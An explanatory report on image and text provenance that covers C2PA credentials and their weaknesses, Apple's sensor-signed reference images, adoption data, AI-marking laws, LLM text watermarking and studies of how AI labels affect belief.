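Golaszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the Pixel 10 Pro and C2PA version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but they say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of their concerns. They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. This may go too far for journalism, because most news pictures currently have no checkable record at all, and faking a newspaper's signature still requires a compromised key or a careless issuer. Their case is stronger for courts, where a wrong result from an approved tool could help convict someone. Most of the fixes they propose are stricter rules, which C2PA could adopt without new cryptography.

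### The Nikon fault

In 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack showed that he could make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image as if it were a genuine photograph, without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography. The camera applied a valid signature to a picture it should not have signed, much as Henry II's clerks had issued a genuine charter for Breamore Priory's invented property.

In November 2025 Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues checked the image with two approved tools. Adobe's tool reported that the signature was valid, and Verifieddit reported that it was invalid. Neither tool reported the cancellation, so even a user who got the right answer could not have learned the reason for it.

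Cancelling a certificate also affects honest photographers. Any tool that checks for cancellation has to treat every picture signed under that certificate as suspect, because a genuine photograph's signature looks no different from the one on a forgery signed by the same camera. Unlike a website, which can recover by getting a new certificate, a photojournalist can't retake last year's pictures.

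### Reversal attacks and doubtful cameras

Young and colleagues worry about a different failure, in which the software works correctly but still misleads people. The reversal attacks they describe work in both directions. To discredit a genuine photograph, an attacker makes a trivial change to it with an AI editing tool, which accurately records that AI was used. A platform that looks only for such a record then labels the picture as AI-made, as happened to Ruth's copy by accident. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers a small copy of the original and marking where the edit was made, so they can see how little changed.

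An attacker can make a synthetic picture look genuine by removing its AI record and signing it as a photograph with a stolen certificate. A checking tool can catch this if somebody has reported the theft and the tool checks such reports, but the security study found that approved tools do not have to check them.

Young and colleagues also doubt that conventional offline cameras can ever provide high confidence, because the owner may be the forger. When Microsoft generates and signs a picture in its data centre, it controls the computers and has good reason to protect the key. A camera or laptop is controlled by its buyer, and the owner of an ordinary computer can modify any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Phones are safer because their operating systems can detect some tampering and keep signing software apart from other apps. Young and colleagues therefore want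 camera makers to build protected hardware into their devices.

As a result, the strongest proof of origin is currently available for pictures that AI made in a data centre, while a genuine photograph depends on a device that its owner might have altered. So credentials are better at showing that a cooperative company's picture is synthetic than at showing that a photograph is real, which is what Nadia wanted to check. Version 2.3 lets a certificate record that a camera signed in a less secure setting, but C2PA has no agreed way to explain this to viewers.

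Young and colleagues advise showing the public only high-confidence results and reserving weaker signals, such as an approximate fingerprint match, for forensic investigators who know how these can mislead. The drawback is that viewers see nothing both when a picture was never signed and when its record was damaged before the picture reached them. Young and colleagues expect that once credentials are common, tools may need to report when they could not establish a picture's origin, much as browsers dropped the padlock and began warning about unencrypted sites instead.

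Their advice seems right for now, because many people read too much into the padlock. But their scheme treats a valid manifest as high-confidence, and Adobe's tool found the signature on the Nikon forgery valid. The public display can only be as reliable as the checks for cancelled certificates behind it.

### Apple's reference images

Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for signing a picture too late, after software has processed it. Modern phones do a great deal of this processing, so an attacker who controls the software can substitute another picture before the signature is added. Apple Reference Image, which arrived with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, signs at the sensor instead:

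1. The photographer chooses Reference mode. The sensor restarts in a special state, signs the pixel data immediately after capture and prevents its own software from changing them.
2. The sensor also signs the technical details that it produces. A separate protected processor, the Secure Enclave, signs the few that come from elsewhere, such as the focal length.
3. The phone puts limits on the time of the photograph. It regularly collects a signed time from Apple, on average every 15 minutes, and keeps the latest. After the photograph it requests another, and the picture must have been taken between the two. A phone that had been offline all day would have a much wider gap.
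4. Raw sensor data are not yet a viewable picture. If the photographer wants a reference image, the phone uploads the data, which Apple calls a digital negative, to Private Cloud Compute. These are Apple servers that prove to the phone which software they are running before it sends them anything. They work out the colours, adjust the tones and compress the result. Outside experts can inspect the software.
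5. Apple's signing service signs the finished image. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple's explanation that it wanted to avoid a public credential for photographers, and even to stop outsiders linking two pictures from the same sensor.
6. A viewer opens the reference image next to the version in circulation and looks for differences.

C2PA's single timestamp shows only that a picture existed by a certain time, so somebody could sign an old picture today. Apple also records an earlier time, which rules that out. A Content Credential lists the changes that editing programs have declared, while Apple gives the viewer an untouched reference image to compare with the edited picture. If the newspaper had published a reference image, Nadia could have seen what the editor cropped out. Apple can also cancel a single photograph, or all the photographs from one sensor, without exposing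 the photographer.

Apple's design is the more convincing protection against a hacked phone, but it concentrates trust in one company, which makes the sensor, certifies the time, develops the picture, signs it and decides which pictures to cancel. Private Cloud Compute has also had flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of the security firm's researchers received $150,000 for finding one. That work did not concern reference images, and the reward suggests that outside inspection is working, but the finding shows that the servers can be attacked.

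Signing at the sensor does not stop someone from photographing a fake image on a screen and getting a valid signature. Developers raised this problem soon after the launch, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Sony has tried to address it by adding 3D depth data to its C2PA signatures at the moment of capture, as Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication* describes. Depth data make the trick harder because they can show that the subject was a flat screen, but they would not expose a staged beating with real actors.

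Few people could use Apple's system at first. The phones went on sale on 18 September 2026 from $1,199, and the feature is off unless the owner turns it on. Apple said the feature would not be available in China at launch because of regulatory requirements, although the phones went on sale there. Buyers in the European Union could develop and view reference images at launch but could not capture them.

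The two systems also don't fit together. Apple relies on its own signature instead of C2PA's trust list, and the viewing tools it announced for app developers run on iPhones, iPads and Macs. Any company may build a tool that checks Content Credentials. A newspaper that received pictures of both kinds would need two checking processes, and its readers would have to learn what two different marks mean. Apple has been more willing to share a standard for AI images, since it planned to add Google's SynthID watermark to most pictures edited with its AI tools by the end of the year. (How many cameras and platforms use each system belongs with the figures on adoption.)

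### Signatures that have to last for decades

Content Credentials can stop passing verification over time. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's secretary of state that tools accepted in January 2025 and rejected a year later, although the file had not changed. The cause was at least partly an expired certificate. This is a problem for election records, which American law requires to be kept for 22 months. C2PA's remedy is to add a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires, which proves that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

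A slower threat is that signature schemes weaken as computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks. RSA signatures with 1024-bit keys were once common, but security experts have long advised against them as too weak. Content Credentials avoid this weakness because C2PA requires RSA keys of at least 2048 bits and also allows other schemes. But people may need to verify a photograph signed today after its signature scheme has become too weak to trust, and if AI speeds up the search for attacks, archives may get less warning than they had with 1024-bit keys.

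If a signature scheme fails, forgers can use it to sign new fakes that appear to be old. Suppose a newspaper signs a photograph in 2026 and the signature scheme fails in 2040. The signature alone would then prove nothing, because a forger could have made it after the scheme failed. If an archive had added a timestamp in 2035 using a stronger scheme, the photograph would still be good evidence, because the forger could not obtain a timestamp from 2035. Someone would have to add another timestamp before the stronger scheme failed. C2PA allows timestamps to be added later for this purpose, but it would first have to fix the flaw that lets people replace them undetected.

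A large newspaper or a national archive could manage this routine, but a bystander who films a police officer and keeps the file on an old phone almost certainly won't. Her recording would become harder to authenticate over time unless a court or an archive took custody of it.

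## How far credentials have spread and what the law requires

An archive can keep a credential valid for decades, but most recordings never get one. For a genuine photograph to reach a viewer with a visible credential, the camera has to sign it, the publisher and the platform have to leave the credential in the file, and the viewer's screen has to show it. Coverage, the share of genuine photographs that pass all four stages, is roughly the product of the four success rates. If each rate were 50 percent, coverage would be about 6 percent, so a high rate at one stage is weak evidence of high coverage.

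Marks on AI-generated media should be counted separately, because each picture OpenAI generates and signs adds to the number of Content Credentials without raising the share of genuine media that arrives signed.

### Cameras, phones and AI generators

Google's Pixel 10 phones, on sale since August 2025, by default sign photographs taken with the built-in camera app. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes this as the step that put provenance into the hands of millions of people. Few other phones do the same. The iPhone 18 Pro signs at the sensor only in a mode that its owner has to choose.

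In early 2025, Samsung's Galaxy S25 attached a credential only to pictures that the owner had edited with AI, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*. The phone would therefore sign a photo of the police officer if the owner used AI to remove a lamp post from it, but not if the owner left it unchanged.

Dedicated cameras started earlier. Leica and Nikon began adding support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm in 2024. But when PetaPixel asked the manufacturers in 2025 why they were moving so slowly, it found that many were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it. In Bicchieri's terms, this is the stable state in which nobody follows the norm, because neither side gains much by going first.

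AI companies have moved faster, partly because they run the computers that make the pictures, but not all of them use credentials. IPTC (2026) reports that Meta's AI tool instead wrote a plain tag into the file, using IPTC's vocabulary for how a picture was made. The tag is unsigned, so anyone can delete it or add it to a genuine photograph.

### What news sites publish

Each month IPTC samples photographs from major news publishers and checks what information is left in the files. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that on 1 July 2026, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22 percent) had a Content Credential. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website, which is part of the sample. OpenAI had signed six of the other 11, so those were probably AI illustrations. Adobe and Canva, which sell editing and design software, had signed the remaining five.

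No camera maker or news publisher was among the signers, though an Adobe signature can follow an earlier one from a camera. The 11 images were on sites in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan, Mauritania, Chad, Cameroon, Japan and Nepal. Many probably had credentials by accident, because someone made the picture with a tool that signs its output and the website didn't remove them.

IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 0.54 percent by 1 November, or about 40 of 7,350 images from 477 sites. That is more than double the July share, but the total does not separate photographs from AI pictures. Four of the images again came from IPTC's own website, and IPTC lists all four as failing validation. IPTC runs the trust list for news publishers and presumably knows how to sign images, so these failures suggest that credentials break easily on ordinary websites.

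In the same crawl, much simpler information was usually missing. News photographers have long written captions, credits and copyright notices into their files, but only 9.9 percent of the images in November had any of IPTC's standard fields, and 377 of the publishers had none in any image. IPTC's *About Metawatch* attributes the loss to publishers' own systems and the delivery networks that shrink images to make pages load faster. Systems that discard a photographer's name will probably discard a credential too. The loss is avoidable, since all 20 images from the German newspaper *taz* kept their metadata. Cloudflare, one of the large delivery networks, has built C2PA into its image processing, according to Digital Camera World's *Tech giant Cloudflare gives a big boost to C2PA and Content Credentials*.

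IPTC's crawl covers the pictures in news articles, so it misses organisations that sign only video. IPTC (2026) reports that Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism and that a Japanese broadcaster has used C2PA in production for a year. In the British government's trial, Government Communications sends readers to an Adobe tool on another website to see the credentials of a minister's picture, whereas Nadia only had to click an icon.

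### What platforms keep and show

In October 2025 *The Washington Post* made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that the file had a credential, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. All eight removed the credential, according to *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description they had to click to see. The test used an AI video, but a platform that strips credentials from every upload would also strip them from footage shot with a signing camera.

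Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test in the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label pictures from their own AI tools.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC then worked out which marks each platform appeared to read, and its analysis explains most of the failures.

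| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Marks it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Credentials from OpenAI and Google, but not Meta's tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's credentials and Meta's tag, but not Google's credentials |
| YouTube | About half | OpenAI's credentials, but not Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Meta's tag in some images, but apparently no credentials |

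LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score but missed files from different companies. Each recognised files from two of the three companies, which would give 67 percent if the companies supplied similar numbers of files. Pinterest missed Google's pictures because Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA standard. These faults are in how companies read each other's files, and their engineers could fix them with existing technology.

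C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. The total includes labels that creators added themselves as well as those from credentials and watermarks, so it doesn't show how many items the software caught. C2PA also gave no figure for how much AI content TikTok hosts. TikTok could have applied billions of labels and still missed most AI videos, as the March audit suggests it did.

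None of these tests used a genuine photograph, so they can't show how often platforms display a credential from a camera. For real media, the best available figure is still IPTC's 0.5%, which measures credentials left in files on news sites, before any social network has handled them.

### What membership counts leave out

Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative has more than 6,000 members, and C2PA has hundreds. Many organisations approve of credentials, but joining does not require a company to sign files or show credentials to users. When the Post ran its test, the owners of several of the platforms that stripped the credentials from its video sat on C2PA's steering committee. Meta was one of them, and in March its AI tool still didn't seem to attach Content Credentials. Twitter left C2PA after Elon Musk bought the company.

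Some members use credentials in ways that outsiders cannot see. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes keep it for internal purposes. That may help moderators, but it cannot help build a trust norm, because people who never see a credential have no reason to think that others check.

### Marking laws by date

Companies did all of this voluntarily until governments began to require marks. The table lists the main laws in the order they take effect.

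| Start date | Place | Who must act | What they must do | Kind of media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | China | AI services and platforms | Put visible labels and hidden tags on AI text, images, audio and video | Synthetic |
| 2 August 2026 | European Union | AI providers with new systems | Add marks that software can read | Synthetic |
| 2 August 2026 | European Union | Organisations and professionals that use AI | Disclose deepfakes and some AI text | Synthetic |
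| 2 August 2026 | California | AI providers with over a million monthly users | Hide a disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | Synthetic |
| 2 December 2026 | European Union | AI providers whose systems were on the market before August | Add marks that software can read | Synthetic |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms | Show provenance data and stop stripping it | Both |
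| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Attach provenance data by default | Genuine |

China's rules go furthest in telling platforms what to do. A platform must check each uploaded file for the hidden tag, which names the AI service and gives the item a reference number. It must label the content as AI-generated if it finds the tag, as possibly AI-generated if there is no tag but the uploader reports using AI, and as suspected of being AI-generated if there is neither but its software detects traces of AI. The labels thus show viewers how strong the evidence is, which the American platforms in Indicator's audits did not attempt. The rules also forbid removing or forging the labels.

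The current text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them (European Commission, *Article 50*, 2026). Those who use the systems, whom the Act calls deployers, must tell people when a picture or recording is a deepfake. They must also disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

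These duties apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. Most popular chatbots and image generators were on the market by August, so the duty to mark probably reached most AI output only in December. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

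The marks can be invisible. The trade publication IP Stars notes that the duty on providers does not expressly require that people be able to perceive them, and questions how often anyone checks a picture with a detection tool. A visible notice has to come from the deployer, and the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. Tom's cousin could therefore generate a fake picture and forward it without saying it is fake, and he would not breach Article 50. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marks on deepfakes among the steps the largest platforms may take to reduce risks, but Article 50 puts no duty on a platform merely for hosting such a picture.

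The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, fills in the technical detail. Companies that sign it promise to put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio and video, and not to strip existing marks from material that users feed into their systems. IPTC (2026) concludes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. If so, the unsigned tag that Meta was using in March would not be enough. By 2 February 2027 the signatories must also give the public a way to find out which company's detector to use on a file, so that fact-checkers don't have to try them all.

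By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, and 103 of them had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). Signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, ByteDance and xAI were not on the list, and neither was Adobe, despite its work on credentials. Article 50 still binds companies that have not signed, but they must convince the authorities that their own marking methods are adequate, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes.

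California's law is the only one in the table that deals with genuine media. Its first stage resembles the European rule but leaves out text. From January 2027, its second stage requires social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users to detect provenance data that follows a recognised standard. They must let users inspect this data and must not knowingly strip it. If Tom's messaging app falls under this rule, his copy of the photograph should arrive with a record of the camera that took it. The duty covers data about devices and editing but not data that could identify a particular user, so he might not learn the photographer's name.

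The third stage covers cameras, phones and voice recorders that manufacturers first produce for sale in California from 2028, but not devices people already own. The new devices must attach provenance data unless the owner chooses otherwise. Manufacturers are unlikely to build a separate phone for California, so the rule could make signing common well beyond the state.

### Watermarks in text

Plain text has nowhere to store a credential, so the European code calls only for a watermark, and only in passages longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words).

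A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every candidate token a probability, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A watermark replaces the random pick with one that only looks random to people without a secret key. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, designed a well-known version while he was working at OpenAI:

1. The software feeds the key and the last few tokens into a function that gives each candidate a number *r* between 0 and 1.
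2. If the model gave a candidate the probability *p*, the software computes *r* to the power 1/*p* and picks the candidate with the highest result. Averaged over possible keys, each token still comes up with probability *p*.
3. Somebody who has the key can later work out *r* for every token in a text and add up the values of −ln(1 − *r*). Text without the watermark averages 1 per token. Watermarked text averages more, because the software favoured tokens with a high *r*.

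Watermark detection is more reliable on longer passages because chance differences even out. Suppose, for illustration, that watermarked text averages a score of 1.3 per token. A human-written passage of 50 tokens would reach that average by luck about once in 40 times, which is far too often to justify accusing a student. For a human-written passage of 200 tokens, it would happen about once in 20,000 times. The watermark is also weak where the next word is nearly certain, as in a quotation, because the software has little room to influence the choice.

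Anthropic signed the code and was among the first companies to describe its watermark in public. In August, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had begun marking everything its AI model Claude produces. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Anthropic's own announcement covered future Claude models and described a mark that adds no hidden characters and cannot identify the user or the chat.

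A scheme like Aaronson's leaves each word as probable as it would be without the watermark. This is a good answer to critics who argued that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the code, said that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the drafters set a threshold.

A more serious objection is that the watermark can mislead readers about what AI contributed. Anthropic described it as showing how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that it also flags text Claude only proofread, although the Act exempts such light editing. If a witness to the demonstration wrote an account of what the officer did and asked Claude to correct her grammar, her account would be flagged. Meanwhile, a newspaper can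 publish an article written entirely by AI without a label if an editor has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. A reader who took the watermark as a sign that a text was made up would doubt the witness and believe the newspaper.

For now, few readers can check whether an AI tool produced a text. The code lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, on the grounds that the results are less reliable than for other media. Byrne (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, that companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had produced a text. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors.

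### Marking the fake or proving the real

Most of these laws start with synthetic media, which is practical because a regulator can contact a few dozen AI companies, while genuine recordings come from billions of devices that people already own. Marks on AI output also prevent many innocent mistakes, such as mistaking an illustration for a news photograph.

*PetaPixel* argued for starting with photographs because proving a picture real is far easier than proving it fake, and if every real photograph had a credential, nobody would need to mark AI images. The Nikon forgery shows that the first claim is too optimistic. The second depends on nearly universal coverage, and with coverage at half of one percent, a missing credential is no reason to doubt a news photograph.

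A missing AI label is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. If platforms never label genuine photographs by mistake but label only a third of AI pictures, the rate in Indicator's first audit, a genuine photograph is 1.5 times as likely as an AI picture to be unlabelled. At LinkedIn's rate in March the ratio is 3, and at Instagram's it is less than 1.2. These ratios apply to pictures uploaded with their marks intact. A person who wants to deceive will strip the marks or use a tool that never adds them, and for those pictures the ratio is close to 1.

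The European and Chinese laws can therefore reduce honest confusion without helping Nadia with a disputed photograph. California's rules for platforms and cameras matter much more for her.

### What courts accept

If the medieval pattern holds, judges would probably be the first to demand credentials, because they can refuse evidence. American courts have not done so. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and a witness who recognises the scene can provide that.

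The committee that drafts the federal rules has considered two changes for AI:

- **Proposed Rule 707** covers results that a machine produces without an expert to explain them, such as an AI program's estimate of how fast a car was going. They would have to meet the same tests of reliability as an expert's testimony. The committee published the text in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the usual timetable it could not be before December 2027.
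- **Draft Rule 901(c)** covers suspected deepfakes. A party who calls a recording an AI fabrication would first have to produce evidence of that. The other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. In 2025 the committee decided to hold this draft in reserve, and it is not in force either.

The first step in draft Rule 901(c) is meant to limit the liar's dividend. In a 2023 case over a fatal crash in California, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge found the argument deeply troubling because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for recorded statements. Courts have also had to deal with actual fakes. In September 2025 another California judge threw out a housing case after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake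 video of a witness. Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it.

Courts have been more willing to accept cryptography for a narrower purpose, showing that a copy matches its original. Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) has let a qualified person certify a copy of digital data in writing, so nobody has to testify about it. Typically a technician copies a phone, runs the original data and the copy through a hash function, and certifies that the two results are identical. The other side gets notice and can object. The certificate shows that the copy is exact, but it doesn't show whether a video on the phone was genuine when it got there. A companion rule, 902(13), does the same for records from a system that a qualified person certifies as accurate. That rule might suit Content Credentials, though neither rule mentions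 them.

European law gives extra weight to the strongest signatures. Under the eIDAS regulation, a qualified electronic seal, an organisation's equivalent of a qualified signature, creates a legal presumption that the data are intact and came from the named organisation. A similar presumption protected a notary's deed in Bologna. A newspaper would need a qualified certificate to benefit, and being on C2PA's trust list doesn't provide one.

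India comes closest to rejecting recordings that lack formal authentication. Its new evidence law, in force since July 2024, requires anyone submitting an electronic record to attach a certificate that includes the record's hash and is partly completed by an expert. In 2020, the Supreme Court held under the older law that a court could not admit a copy without the certificate then required, but that a person who brings the original device and testifies about it does not need one. On that reasoning, a court could still admit a bystander's video of the officer if she brought her phone and testified about it.

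## How people judge labelled, signed and unmarked media

An Indian judge who doubts a bystander's video can ask the bystander to bring her phone to court. Most people who see the video online have only the footage, a caption and any mark the platform displays, and they decide within seconds whether to believe it. Researchers have tested how these marks affect belief, mostly by asking people to rate posts in online surveys. They have studied AI labels more than credentials on genuine photographs, but Nadia's case depends on credentials.

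### What an AI label does to a picture

*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports an experiment with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw twelve imitation Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six contained news photographs of real events, and six contained AI images that had circulated on social media, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. All participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place.

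Either label lowered the rating of an AI image by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). The two wordings had practically the same effect, so participants probably took both as a general warning. Nine points is a modest drop for a notice that a machine made the picture, though someone could reasonably think the event was real and only the picture was artificial.

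### The implied authenticity effect

The researchers mainly wanted to measure the implied authenticity effect, a rise in belief in unlabelled pictures when other pictures carry AI labels. Participants who had seen labels rated the unlabelled pictures about 2 points higher than the control group did, roughly a fifth the size of the direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same pattern with political news posts in two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents in total. When only some of the AI images were labelled, as happens on platforms, respondents thought the unlabelled content more authentic.

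Such a rise can be reasonable. In the German experiment, half of the twelve pictures were AI-made, but only three of the nine without a label were. A participant who knew this should have raised their estimate of the chance that an unlabelled picture was genuine from 50 to 67 percent. Participants did not know the proportions, and the 2-point rise was much smaller. Trusting unlabelled pictures more is dangerous mainly outside the laboratory, where some fakes are unlabelled because their makers removed the marks on purpose.

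Unlabelled genuine photographs rose by 2.4 points and unlabelled AI images by 1.1, though the second increase could be due to chance. The implied authenticity effect would be partly welcome if it mostly benefited genuine photographs, but Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to show that the two increases really differ.

In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues had found something similar with fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines. People believed headlines with a warning less and headlines without one more, though the increase was only about a third as large as the decrease. The increase disappeared when the researchers marked some headlines "Verified", presumably because people no longer took a missing warning as approval. This is a good argument for credentials, since marking genuine pictures might stop people from treating every unlabelled picture as approved. Nobody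 seems to have tested this with photographs.

### When labels make true stories less believable

People often take an AI label as a judgement on the whole story, not just the picture. In two experiments with 11,044 respondents, labels lowered belief in political posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues varied whether an image was AI-generated separately from whether the claim posted with it was true. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people, half in the United States and half in the European Union. Human-made and AI images each appeared with equal numbers of true and false claims, and participants said whether they believed each claim. Some participants saw no labels, some saw a label on every AI image, and some saw labels of which a third were wrong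 or missing.

Participants rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 percent of the time when labels were in use, compared with 82.1 percent without them. But with labels, they were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with genuine photographs. An example of the latter would be a real photograph of a riot with the wrong city in its caption. Participants may have taken a missing label as a sign that somebody had checked the story, or looking out for AI may have distracted them from older kinds of deception. The researchers could not tell which.

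The gains and losses almost cancelled out. Without labels, participants accepted 43 percent of true claims and 28 percent of false ones. With labels, they accepted 41 percent of true claims and the same 28 percent of false ones, so they became very slightly worse at telling truth from falsehood. The difference was only just statistically significant, which is too weak a result to conclude that labels do net harm, but it is fair to conclude that they did not make people better judges of the news in general.

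The group with faulty labels comes closest to Ruth's situation, because some of its genuine photographs carried an AI label by mistake. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that this group's belief in true claims shown with genuine photographs was not significantly lower than the correctly labelled group's. This is only weakly reassuring, because each participant saw the wrong label on just two of the six posts of this kind, and the analysis averaged over all six. Missing labels had a clearer effect, as participants rejected false claims less often when the accompanying AI images had no label.

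In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang asked 433 Chinese readers to rate the credibility of eight short posts about food safety and disease, all written by GPT-4. Some posts carried a red notice that the text "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts and raised that of false ones. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people in a pilot test found believable and false ones that they mostly did not. The notice may simply have made readers less sure of their first impression, which would explain why both ratings moved towards the middle. Readers might also think an AI model knows more about food safety than an anonymous stranger does.

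### Arguments with an AI label

Labels seem to have much less effect when readers can judge a text on its reasoning. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message, written by GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes or importing medicines. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

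The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, yet their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, and a difference of more than about 2 points in either direction is unlikely. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

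This does not contradict the results for pictures. A reader can judge an argument for paying athletes regardless of who wrote it. But a picture of an officer striking a man is evidence of the act only if it came from a camera at the scene, so a reader who learns that AI made the picture loses the reason to believe it. The four policies were also little known, and few people had firm opinions on them. Results might differ for a message on abortion, or for a text that reports facts a reader cannot check. The experiment was run in July 2024, and people's responses to AI writing may have changed since.

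### Suspicion of real photographs

In Britain, many people already suspect that genuine news photographs are artificial. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, asked 2,870 British adults to read a real article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics. Above the text was either the news agency's photograph or a closely matching AI image. Half the participants in each group also saw a line beneath the picture crediting the photographer or identifying the image as AI-generated.

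| Picture | Line beneath it | Share who said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | None | 47.2% |
| Genuine photograph | Photographer's credit | 42.9% |
| AI image | None | 45.8% |
| AI image | AI label | 51.6% |

Without a label beneath the picture, participants could not tell the photograph from the AI image. Even with the label, almost half of those who saw the AI image said it was not AI-generated, although readers spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page. The question came afterwards and allowed only yes or no, so many answers were probably guesses. The 47.2 percent therefore overstates how many people firmly believed the photograph was fake, but it shows that few were sure it was real.

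The picture and the line beneath it did not measurably affect demand for the site's newsletter. In every group, between 36.5 and 39.3 percent of people asked for it. People's beliefs about the picture mattered much more. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and they rated the site as less accurate and trustworthy. The same was true of people who had seen the genuine photograph but wrongly thought it was AI-generated.

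Some of this gap may exist because people who already distrusted the site were quicker to suspect its pictures. Adena and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the label, which they had assigned at random and which made people more likely to think the AI image was artificial. The test supported the drop in the site's ratings, but its estimate for newsletter sign-ups was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

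Suspicion appears to hurt news organisations even when they have done nothing wrong, so they have a reason to show that their photographs are real. But a printed credit reduced the suspicion by only about four points. A Content Credential may not do much better if it is just another small line under a picture.

### Credentials on news pictures

In an early study of credentials, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) asked 595 people from the United States and Britain to rate nine posts in an imitation Twitter feed, first without credentials and then with an icon on each picture or video that opened its history. The researchers built these histories largely from fact-checkers' findings about each item.

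About half of the participants saw only valid histories. The others saw some that were incomplete, meaning somebody had edited the file in a program that does not support the standard, and some that were invalid, meaning somebody had tampered with the record. Nobody explained these terms to them, just as platforms rarely explain new symbols. The table shows how trust changed between the two rounds, on a five-point scale. Honest posts are those whose claims matched what the picture showed.

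| What the credential showed | Change in trust, honest posts | Change in trust, misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and so were all the others | +0.05 (could be chance) | −0.24 |
| Valid, but some others were faulty | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

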